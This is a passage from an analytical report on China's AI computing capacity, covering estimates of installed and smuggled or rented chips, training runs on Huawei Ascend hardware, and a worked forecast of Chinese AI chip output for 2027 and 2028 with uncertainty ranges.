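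The overall 90% interval is probably too wide. Its low and high ends are almost exactly the sums of the four estimates' low and high ends, and all four estimates are unlikely to be too low or too high at once. However, the intervals for smuggling and rental rest on guesses about activity that people try to hide.

### Counting uses

Corvino, in *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, estimated demand in these steps:

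1. Inference for chatbots, business software, recommendation systems, surveillance and other uses needs 237,000 H100e running continuously.
2. Chips set aside for inference are busy only 55% of the time, so companies need about 431,000 H100e.
3. Training uses 298 million H100e-hours a year. This figure starts from the 2.788 million hours that DeepSeek reported for its V3 model, raised by half for likely underreporting, and then allows for several runs by each large lab, smaller labs, failed runs and research.
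4. Each training chip works for four months a year at 80% use, or 2,336 hours. Dividing 298 million by 2,336 gives a training cluster of about 128,000 H100e.
5. Together these make 558,000 H100e. Only 20% of all the chips China has are in use at a given moment, so the total is 2.8 million.

The "training cluster" is a national total for about twenty large and mid-sized organisations, plus specialised uses such as video models and self-driving simulation. It makes up 23% of the 558,000 H100e in step 5 but under 5% of the final 2.8 million H100e. Training takes about an eighth of the computing power in use, measured in hours of work.

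The last step matters most and has the least evidence behind it. It also seems to count idle chips twice. Steps 2 and 4 already allow for idle chips, and step 5 then divides by the share of all chips working at a given moment. In this estimate, only about 271,000 H100e are working on average, 237,000 on inference and 34,000 on training. Dividing that by 20% gives 1.4 million.

| Share of all chips in use | Total by Corvino's method | Total if idle chips count once |
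|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.6 million | 2.7 million |
| 20% | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| 30% | 1.9 million | 0.9 million |

The original calculation works if 20% is the share of chips installed in working clusters, whether or not they are in use. But that would leave four-fifths of China's chips in transit, in reserve or not yet running, which is hard to believe during a shortage.

The two estimates also cover different things. Corvino applies the 20% to chips that China has bought, while over a third of Zakaria's total is rented, so their agreement is mostly a coincidence. The count of chips is the better guide, and 1.8 million H100e inside China at the end of 2025 is a reasonable central figure.

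### Training on Chinese chips

The best-known attempt to train a leading model on Ascends failed. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek, encouraged by the authorities, had tried to train its R2 model on them but had not completed a successful run, even with Huawei engineers on site. The newspaper's sources blamed unstable hardware, slow links between chips and weak software. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept the Ascends for inference.

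Huawei had more success with its own Pangu models. In 2025 it reported pretraining one with 135 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns) on 8,192 Ascends, and another with 718 billion on about 6,000. In September 2026 it released the training code for a newer version, according to TechNode's *Huawei open-sources openPangu-2.0 pretraining, SFT and RL code* (2026). Huawei can assign its best engineers to its own models, so Pangu was weak evidence that other companies could train large models on Ascends.

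China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, provides better evidence, though Huawei engineers helped. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models trained entirely on Ascends, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters on 8,192 devices. Before one large run, the model's error during training followed a different path on Ascends than on another type of chip. The team compared the calculations step by step and traced the problem to a software difference in weight decay, a routine adjustment that keeps the model's parameters small. Such a fault can waste weeks of computing time if nobody finds it before a run starts.

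The company's next model, Xing 4, has 285 billion parameters. According to *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the team pretrained it on 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and designed it to suit the chip. The 910C is good at multiplying large matrices but weaker at other arithmetic and at moving data to and from memory. The team therefore chose 45 wide layers instead of 60 narrower ones, which made training about 10% faster. In tests on 1,024 chips, software changes cut the time per training step from 36.4 to 24.5 seconds.

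| Model | Stage done on Chinese chips | Parameters | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangu Ultra MoE, Huawei, 2025 | Pretraining | 718 billion | About 6,000 Ascends |
| Qianfan-VL, Baidu, 2025 | Further pretraining of an existing model | — | Over 5,000 Baidu Kunlun P800s |
| Largest TeleChat3, China Telecom, 2025 | Full training | 1.1 trillion | 8,192 Ascends |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Shenzhen team, 2026 | Post-training | 1.6 trillion | About 1,000 Ascend 910Cs |
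| Xing 4, China Telecom, 2026 | Pretraining | 285 billion | 8,192 Ascend 910Cs |

The Baidu entry comes from Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), which also reports that Ant Group trained its Ling model on a mix of Nvidia, Ascend and Cambricon chips.

Xing 4 seems to be a good model but not a leading one. Zhidongxi's *国芯训国模，真交卷了* (2026) reports that a preview version came third in the coding and agent rankings of SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark. The two models above it in the agent ranking were DeepSeek's and Zhipu's "Flash" models, which are usually the smaller, cheaper versions.

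The AI company Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, an image generator, entirely on Ascends. Image generators are much smaller than leading language models. Some articles claimed that Zhipu had also trained its flagship language model, GLM-5, on Ascends, but Shen's statement four months later suggests this was wrong or at least unconfirmed.

A Shenzhen team used these chips to train DeepSeek-V4-Pro further after DeepSeek had finished it, mainly on operations research, the mathematics of scheduling and logistics. DeepSeek did not pretrain the model on these chips. James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, puts the cluster at about 1,000 chips. According to the team's report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), the chips did useful work at only 11.67% of their rated speed with the publicly available training setup. The team raised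 this to 34.22% through software changes, which helped that job as much as nearly tripling the number of chips.

DeepSeek may now try again, this time with its V5 model, which it plans to train on Ascends, according to industry sources in TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Alibaba may be doing something similar with its own T-Head chips. A November headline on 第一财经's Chinese business news page *中电信发布基于昇腾超节点训练千亿参数MoE大模型Xing4.1-Preview* (2026) says the Qwen team is already training its next model on them.

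These cases make it likely that a well-funded Chinese lab can now pretrain a large model on about 8,000 Ascend chips. But they are very weak evidence about chip output, because a cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs is only 1.3% of the roughly 610,000 that Huawei had made by the end of 2025, and the cluster's chips may well contain foreign parts.

### How long a frontier run would take

Researchers measure the size of a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations. The time it takes is:

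> seconds = total operations ÷ (chips × operations per second per chip × efficiency)

A training run of 5×10²⁶ operations on 100,000 Ascend 950DTs would take about 190 days at 30% efficiency. Epoch AI puts each chip's speed at 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, so the cluster would perform 3×10¹⁹ useful operations per second and finish in 1.67×10⁷ seconds. The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

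| Cluster | Efficiency | Time for 5×10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 30% | 190 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 34% | 170 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs | 12% | 480 days |
| 100,000 Ascend 950DTs, using 16-bit arithmetic | 30% | 390 days |
| 8,192 Ascend 910Cs, using 16-bit arithmetic | 30% | 8 years |
| 300,000 Nvidia B300s | 30% | 8 or 9 days |

The 30% is plausible for a cluster of a few thousand chips. Huawei reported about that figure for its 718-billion-parameter Pangu model, and the Shenzhen team did slightly better on a smaller cluster. But 30% is optimistic for 100,000 chips, about twelve times as many as the largest runs above used. Communication took 52% of the chips' working time in the Shenzhen team's measurements, and it tends to get harder as clusters grow. The example also assumes 8-bit arithmetic throughout, but many labs do much of their training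 in 16-bit, which probably halves the 950DT's speed. The training run could therefore realistically take closer to a year.

Outside researchers estimated that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5×10²⁶ operations to train. American labs rarely publish such numbers, but their largest runs in late 2026 are probably bigger. The last row of the table corresponds roughly in size to the campus Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas.

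Chinese runs with published details are much smaller than the example. DeepSeek V3's 2.788 million chip-hours come to 3–6×10²⁴ operations at 30% efficiency, about a hundredth as many. If China Telecom ran its 8,192 910Cs for three months at the same efficiency, they performed about 1.5×10²⁵ operations. DeepSeek and others have probably done larger runs since V3, but Corvino's training budget for the whole country is only 3–6×10²⁶ operations a year at 30% efficiency, enough for about one run the size of the example.

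Assembling a cluster of 100,000 950DTs would be difficult but not impossible. Huawei's estimated output for 2026 is 150,000, so a company would need two-thirds of it to build the cluster this year. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000, which could finish the example run in about four months if it used them all for training. But it will need many of them to serve its users, and Huawei will probably deliver most of the 160,000 in 2027.

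### Smuggled and rented chips

Chinese labs can also train large models on smuggled chips. Estimates of smuggling are uncertain because investigators see only the cases that are exposed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) found evidence in indictments and news investigations that nearly 300,000 H100e had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Allowing for undetected smuggling, it put the total at 660,000, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Zakaria's estimate of 452,000 is within that range. A single case, a plot by executives of the server maker Supermicro to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China, raised Zakaria's median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000.

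Rental is probably larger. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, puts it at 670,000 to 9 million H100e. The low end counts reported deals, and the high end counts almost every chip that cloud companies could rent out after supplying the American frontier labs. King thinks the true number is near the low end, which is close to Zakaria's 1 million.

Chinese companies seem able to use chips rented abroad for large training runs. Zakaria doubted this because of the delay in sending data to another country, but during training the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre, so the distance to the engineers hardly matters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Alibaba and ByteDance have already trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

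Carnegie also reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200s. At Zakaria's rate of 2.5 H100e per chip, that is 37,500 H100e, equivalent to 75,000 Ascend 950DTs, or about half of Huawei's estimated 950DT output for 2026.

Even with all these sources, Chinese labs have far less computing power than their American rivals. Google's TPUs alone amount to almost 4 million H100e, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*. When the Chinese lab MiniMax launched its M4 model in December 2026, its founder scored the model 50 out of 100 and said limited computing power was the biggest constraint in building it, according to Chi and Xu (2026), *China's AI shifts to software-hardware synergized iteration*.

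The November 2026 rule on data centres that serve Chinese companies threatens the rental route. Its threshold of about 760 H100s applies to the combined total across linked sites. Morrison Foerster notes that data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Many Chinese customers have contracts of five to seven years, and it is unclear how many of those contracts the government will let continue.

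If Chinese companies lost half of their rented computing power, they would need about 500,000 H100e to replace it. That is equivalent to a million 950DTs, and more than half of what all Chinese designers probably made in 2026. The rule would make labs more eager to train on Ascends and might persuade them to spend more on the software, but it would not increase Huawei's memory supply.

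## A worked forecast for 2027 and 2028

The forecast below is this reference's own calculation. It adds up the estimated number of chips that each source of memory can support, because memory will probably run out before logic dies do. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and redo the sum with a calculator to see how much the forecast changes.

### What it counts and who could check it

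The forecast gives two quantities for each year, both in H100e:

- **All-Chinese output** covers AI chips designed in China whose logic and memory dies all come from Chinese companies' factories in China. (SK Hynix's plant in Wuxi doesn't qualify.)
- **Chinese-designed output** covers every AI chip that a Chinese company designed, wherever its parts come from.

Both count working packages finished between 1 January and 31 December, sold or unsold. Both use Epoch AI's conversion, based on 8-bit speed.

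Nobody will ever know either number exactly. Epoch AI's running estimates are the best measure of Chinese-designed output, and a figure for 2027 should be reasonably firm by the end of 2028. Cambricon will publish its own chip count in its annual report by the end of April each year. Huawei's September conference offers a partial check. Xu (2025) said in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* that Huawei had deployed more than 300 of its 384-chip systems, and a year later the company reported more than 1,000 supernodes. If all the new ones have 384 chips, they contain about 270,000 910Cs.

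Output of chips made only with Chinese parts is harder to determine because it depends on teardowns. TechInsights finished its first analyses of the 910C about five months after Huawei launched the system built around it, and a handful of samples isn't enough to work out what share of chips use which parts. An estimate for 2027 may stay rough until 2029.

### How to combine the uncertainties

People tend to misjudge quantities like these by a multiple, not by a fixed amount. The method therefore measures the spread of each input, called s, from its 90% interval:

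> s = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and 3.29 is the width of the middle 90% of a bell curve in standard deviations. The 90% interval runs from the median divided by e^(1.645 × s) to the median multiplied by the same number. An s of 0.42 means a factor of two in each direction.

When independent inputs multiply, their medians multiply and the squares of their s values add. When independent quantities add, their medians roughly add. The total's s comes from multiplying each quantity's s by its share of the total, squaring the results, adding them and taking the square root.

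### The inputs

A "stack" here means 24 GB of HBM, so a taller stack of 36 GB counts as one and a half.

| Input | 2027: median (90% interval) | s | 2028: median (90% interval) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM wafers started in time | 220,000 (110,000–440,000) | 0.42 | 460,000 (230,000–920,000) | 0.42 |
| Share of stacks that work | 28% (16–49%) | 0.34 | 40% (25–64%) | 0.29 |
| Packaging yield, HBM chips | 70% (60–82%) | 0.09 | 70% (60–82%) | 0.09 |
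| Stacks per HBM chip | 6 (4–9) | — | 10 (7–14) | — |
| H100e per HBM chip | 0.6 (0.45–0.8) | — | 0.9 (0.65–1.25) | — |
| H100e per stack | 0.10 (0.08–0.125) | 0.14 | 0.09 (0.065–0.125) | 0.20 |
| Finished chips without HBM | 1.2 million (0.6–2.4 million) | 0.42 | 1.2 million (0.5–2.9 million) | 0.53 |
| H100e per chip without HBM | 0.5 (0.4–0.625) | 0.14 | 0.7 (0.45–1.1) | 0.27 |
| Share of those with all-Chinese dies | 70% (50–98%) | 0.20 | 70% (50–98%) | 0.20 |
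| Smuggled stacks | 500,000 (50,000–2 million) | 1.12 | 500,000 (50,000–2 million) | 1.12 |
| Stacks left over from 2024 | 0 (0–1 million) | — | 0 | — |

Wang and colleagues' expected path for CXMT would give 385,000 wafers for chips finished in 2027 and 725,000 for 2028. The medians here are about 40% lower because CXMT was still only preparing for limited production of HBM3E in late October 2026, and it earns better margins on ordinary memory. Wang and colleagues think the shortage of ordinary memory could last through 2028, which would prolong CXMT's incentive to make it instead of HBM.

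**Yield.** The 2027 yield is an average over wafers started between August 2026 and July 2027, many of them in the difficult first months. One reason to expect improvement is that CXMT has sent customers both a standard HBM3E design and an update meant to raise yields, according to a Reuters report relayed in *CXMT to start AI memory production* (Popa, 2026). These wafer and yield figures give 4 million working stacks in 2027 and 12 million in 2028, matching the central guesses from the evidence on memory.

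**Speed and memory per chip.** The calculation uses H100e per memory stack because chips with more stacks are usually faster. This ratio varies less than speed or stack count, and treating those two as independent would exaggerate the uncertainty. Xu gives 8-bit speeds equal to 0.5 H100e for the Ascend 950, 1 for the 960 and 2 for the 970. A 950DT with four stacks therefore provides 0.125 H100e per stack, and a 960DT with twelve provides 0.083. The 970 would provide 0.17 because it doubles the 960's speed but keeps its 288 GB of memory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Ascend NPU roadmap examined*. However, few if any 970s will exist before 2029.

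Other designers will compete for the same stacks. Alibaba's T-Head and Cambricon are already testing CXMT's HBM3E and could use it in products in 2027, according to *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* in Tom's Hardware. Since the forecast covers all Chinese designers, it doesn't require a guess about how they will divide the supply.

**Chips without HBM.** Huawei probably made about 650,000 chips without HBM in 2026, mostly late in the year. Other companies also sell some. The median forecast for 2028 is no higher than for 2027 because buyers will prefer chips with HBM once they can get them. Each chip should be faster, though, because of Huawei's 960PR. Morgan Stanley's forecast for 2027 implies more than 3 million chips, above the top of the range here, but it probably includes many small ones.

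The least certain input may be the source of the slower memory. CXMT makes plenty of it, but nobody has published a teardown of a 950PR, and engineers found both CXMT and Samsung memory in the same model of Huawei phone. The 70% figure reflects this uncertainty.

### The arithmetic

Each wafer holds about 65 stacks before losses.

> Chinese HBM, 2027: 220,000 × 65 × 28% × 70% × 0.10 ≈ 280,000 H100e
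>
> Chinese HBM, 2028: 460,000 × 65 × 40% × 70% × 0.09 ≈ 750,000 H100e

For 2027, the sum of the squares of the four s values is 0.42² + 0.34² + 0.09² + 0.14² = 0.32, so s for that line is √0.32 ≈ 0.57. The other lines use the same calculation.

| Source of memory | 2027 (H100e) | s | 2028 (H100e) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese HBM | 280,000 | 0.57 | 750,000 | 0.56 |
| Slower memory, all chips | 600,000 | 0.44 | 840,000 | 0.59 |
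| Slower memory, all-Chinese chips only | 420,000 | 0.49 | 590,000 | 0.63 |
| Smuggled HBM | 35,000 | 1.13 | 32,000 | 1.14 |
| **All-Chinese output** | **700,000** | **0.37** | **1.3 million** | **0.42** |
| **Chinese-designed output** | **920,000** | **0.34** | **1.6 million** | **0.40** |

All-Chinese output is the sum of the first and third rows, and Chinese-designed output is the sum of the first, second and fourth. The leftover stacks have a median of zero, but at the top of their range they would add about 80,000 H100e in 2027.

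Chinese-designed output hardly grows in 2027. The estimates for 2026 were 700,000 H100e for Huawei and 200,000 for everyone else. About 280,000 of Huawei's total came from 910Cs with stockpiled Korean memory, which Huawei can't repeat, and growth in other production only just replaces them. All-Chinese output nearly triples in 2027, from about 250,000 H100e in 2026 on the same basis.

The inputs aren't quite independent. If CXMT's HBM falls short, Huawei will build more chips with slower memory and smugglers will earn more, which narrows the range of totals. The possibility of a ban or an accident stopping CXMT's factories widens the range, because it would cut the supply of both kinds of memory.

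### Are there enough logic dies?

A die the size of the Ascend 950's provides about 0.25 H100e. If 30% of packages with HBM and 20% of those without it fail, Chinese firms would have to start packages with 1.2 million H100e of logic in 2027 and 2.2 million in 2028. That takes 4.8 million dies in 2027 and 8.7 million in 2028. At 70 good dies per wafer, SMIC and its partners would need about 5,700 wafers a month for 2027 and 10,400 for 2028.

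China's 7 nm-class capacity is probably around 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2026. Even 25,000, the bottom of the estimated range, would cover the 10,400 wafers for AI chips and the 7,000 to 12,000 that Huawei's phones and other Kirin products seem to need. Logic capacity would start to be a constraint only if output reached 4 to 5 million H100e in 2028, which would take around 30,000 wafers a month for AI chips alone.

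### Two adjustments

The first adjustment is for factories that don't work yet. CXMT's new HBM stacking plant in Shanghai has already been delayed once. I assume that a quarter of the 2027 stacks and half of the 2028 stacks have to pass through it or plants like it. Experienced operators have succeeded with new plants about three times in four, so I cut Chinese HBM output by 6% in 2027 (a quarter of a quarter) and by 12.5% in 2028. This lowers the totals by about 2% for 2027 and 6–7% for 2028. I count no output from the planned memory production at SwaySure or from the logic factories around Shenzhen. At least one of the logic plants has a 35–40% chance of making Ascend dies by the end of 2028, but extra logic dies wouldn't increase the number of chips.

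Adding medians has a small bias in the other direction. Each source of memory could exceed its median by more than it could fall short of it, so the median of the total is 6–10% above the sum of the medians. The two corrections nearly cancel, so the medians stay unchanged.

The second adjustment, which matters more, widens the spreads to reflect past forecast errors. Forecasts of the next year's output were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.7, or 0.53 in natural logs. That is well above the 0.34 the model gives for Chinese-designed output in 2027, presumably because forecasters miss things that aren't in their list of inputs, such as a chip that doesn't need HBM. The missing part is √(0.53² − 0.34²) = 0.41, and the table below adds it to each 2027 spread, again by squares. For 2028 the added part is 0.5, since another year leaves more room for surprises. The 0.5 is a judgement, because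 there are no scored forecasts made two years ahead.

A stricter reading of the record would widen the ranges further by raising s to about 0.66, because the typical miss on a bell curve is only 0.8 of a standard deviation. But the two worst forecasts in that record both left out chips without HBM, which this forecast includes.

| | Median (H100e) | 90% interval before | 90% interval after |
|---|---|---|---|
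| All-Chinese, 2027 | 700,000 | 380,000–1.3 million | 280,000–1.7 million |
| Chinese-designed, 2027 | 920,000 | 530,000–1.6 million | 380,000–2.2 million |
| All-Chinese, 2028 | 1.3 million | 650,000–2.6 million | 450,000–3.8 million |
| Chinese-designed, 2028 | 1.6 million | 830,000–3.1 million | 560,000–4.6 million |

The widened spreads also give the chance of passing a threshold, which is the area under the standard normal curve to the right of ln(threshold ÷ median) ÷ s.

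| Chance of more than... | 500,000 H100e | 1 million | 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-Chinese, 2027 | 73% | 26% | 3% |
| Chinese-designed, 2027 | 87% | 44% | 7% |
| All-Chinese, 2028 | 93% | 66% | 25% |
| Chinese-designed, 2028 | 97% | 77% | 36% |

### The largest training run

Training needs fast memory, so only chips with HBM count here. There are about 315,000 H100e of these in 2027 and 780,000 in 2028, including those made with smuggled memory. If one company gets a quarter of a year's supply and uses all of it for a single 120-day training run at 30% of the rated 8-bit speed, each H100e performs about 6×10²¹ operations.

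| | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest cluster | 80,000 H100e | 195,000 H100e |
| Largest run | 5×10²⁶ operations | 1.2×10²⁷ operations |
| 90% interval for the run (uncertainty in chip supply only) | 1.6×10²⁶ – 1.6×10²⁷ | 3.5×10²⁶ – 4×10²⁷ |
| If only 23% of the company's chips are free for training | 1.1×10²⁶ operations | 2.8×10²⁶ operations |

In 2027 a single Chinese company could, at a stretch, match the estimated size of the training run for Grok 4, which was released in July 2025. The bottom row is more realistic because the company also needs chips to serve users. Older chips would add some compute, but no published Ascend run has used much more than 8,000 chips, and 16-bit arithmetic would halve the numbers.

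In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's Ascend data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. If Colossus 2 has about the capacity of 300,000 B300s, Horinger has around 80,000 H100e, so a cluster of that size is believable.

Huawei's own plans go much further. It intends to offer a cluster of more than a million Ascend 960s in late 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils Atlas 950 SuperCluster*. At 288 GB per chip, one such cluster would need 12 million stacks, which equals the entire median forecast of Chinese HBM supply for 2028. The million-chip figure looks like what the network could support. SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市* (2026) reports that Huawei cut the largest linked 960 system from 15,488 chips to 4,096 in September, and that experts blamed limited production capacity and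 HBM supply.

### Why other outlooks differ

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make just under 1 million H100e in 2028 from Chinese HBM alone. The comparable forecast here is about half that, or roughly 65% of the 750,000 H100e for all designers. Most of the gap comes from wafers, because Epoch AI uses Wang and colleagues' path for CXMT in full, while the median here assumes that CXMT falls well short of it. The total here for Chinese-designed chips is still higher than Epoch AI's figure because it includes other companies and chips with slower memory.

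The choice of unit also matters. Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2028 output at 2.8 million H100-equivalents by memory bandwidth, nearly three times its estimate by computing speed. Memory bandwidth is the better measure for readers who mainly care about serving models to users.

The analyst firm Futurum is more optimistic. Its *Escape Velocity* forecasts that China will become independent in memory in 2027 or 2028 and describes China's HBM as one generation behind. Futurum bases this partly on CXMT's quarterly revenue, which grew 20-fold between early 2023 and the end of 2025. But Wang and colleagues report that CXMT's average price rose 63% in the third quarter of 2025 and another 68% in the fourth. The price therefore nearly tripled in those two quarters, and the volume of memory grew much more slowly than revenue.

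A maker can also be one generation behind in design and much further behind in output. If Futurum's view held, with CXMT starting all 725,000 HBM wafers for 2028 and reaching SK Hynix's 70% yield, CXMT would make 33 million stacks and Chinese-designed output would be about 2.9 million H100e. The chance of reaching that level is roughly one in six in this forecast, so Futurum may be right, but nearly everything at CXMT would have to go well.

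McGuire argued in 2025 that China's domestic output would not match three million H200s until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. H200s have the same rated speed as H100s, so this fits this forecast's estimate of about a 16% chance that Chinese-designed output will pass 3 million H100e in 2028.

### What would change the forecast

The table shows how far six events would move each median. Most of the percentages come from changing one input and recalculating. For example, if the 960PR uses ordinary memory and reaches about 2 H100e, the average speed of chips without HBM in 2028 rises from 0.7 to 1.1 H100e, which adds 480,000 H100e.

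| Event | All-Chinese, 2027 | All-Chinese, 2028 | Chinese-designed, 2027 | Chinese-designed, 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's half-year report in August 2027 lists HBM separately, at 5% of sales or more | +10% | +15% | +8% | +12% |
| Two independent reports put CXMT's HBM yield above 50% by mid-2027 | +10% | +21% | +8% | +17% |
| A teardown of a 950DT or 960DT finds Korean HBM | −12% | −11% | −5% | −5% |
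| The United States and its allies restrict the tools for thinning and bonding memory dies | 0 | −11% | 0 | −9% |
| The Shenzhen price of an HBM3E stack falls from $4,000 to below $1,500 by mid-2027 | +5% | +5% | +10% | +8% |
| Huawei ships the 960PR with ordinary memory at about 2 H100e | +6% | +25% | +7% | +30% |

A teardown of the lower-end 950PR would be the most useful one to wait for. If the chip contained foreign memory, the Chinese share of such chips might drop from 70% to 40%, and all-Chinese output in 2027 would fall by about a quarter, though Chinese-designed output wouldn't change.

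New equipment controls would work slowly because Chinese buyers have been stocking up on tools that are still unrestricted. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a Dutch maker of bonding machines, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter. A ban in 2027 would mostly reduce output in 2029 and later.

A fall in the HBM price could mean better yields at CXMT, more smuggling or a glut elsewhere, so chip prices are a useful second indicator. Popa reports that Huawei, Cambricon and two smaller designers raised their chip prices by 20–50% in September 2026 as memory costs rose. If those increases reversed while demand stayed strong, memory would probably be getting easier to obtain.

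A political decision could change the forecast most. If the United States allowed 5 million stacks of foreign HBM into China in 2027, Chinese-designed output that year could rise by nearly 40%, with no gain in all-Chinese output. News of another large SMIC expansion should barely change the 2027 and 2028 medians.
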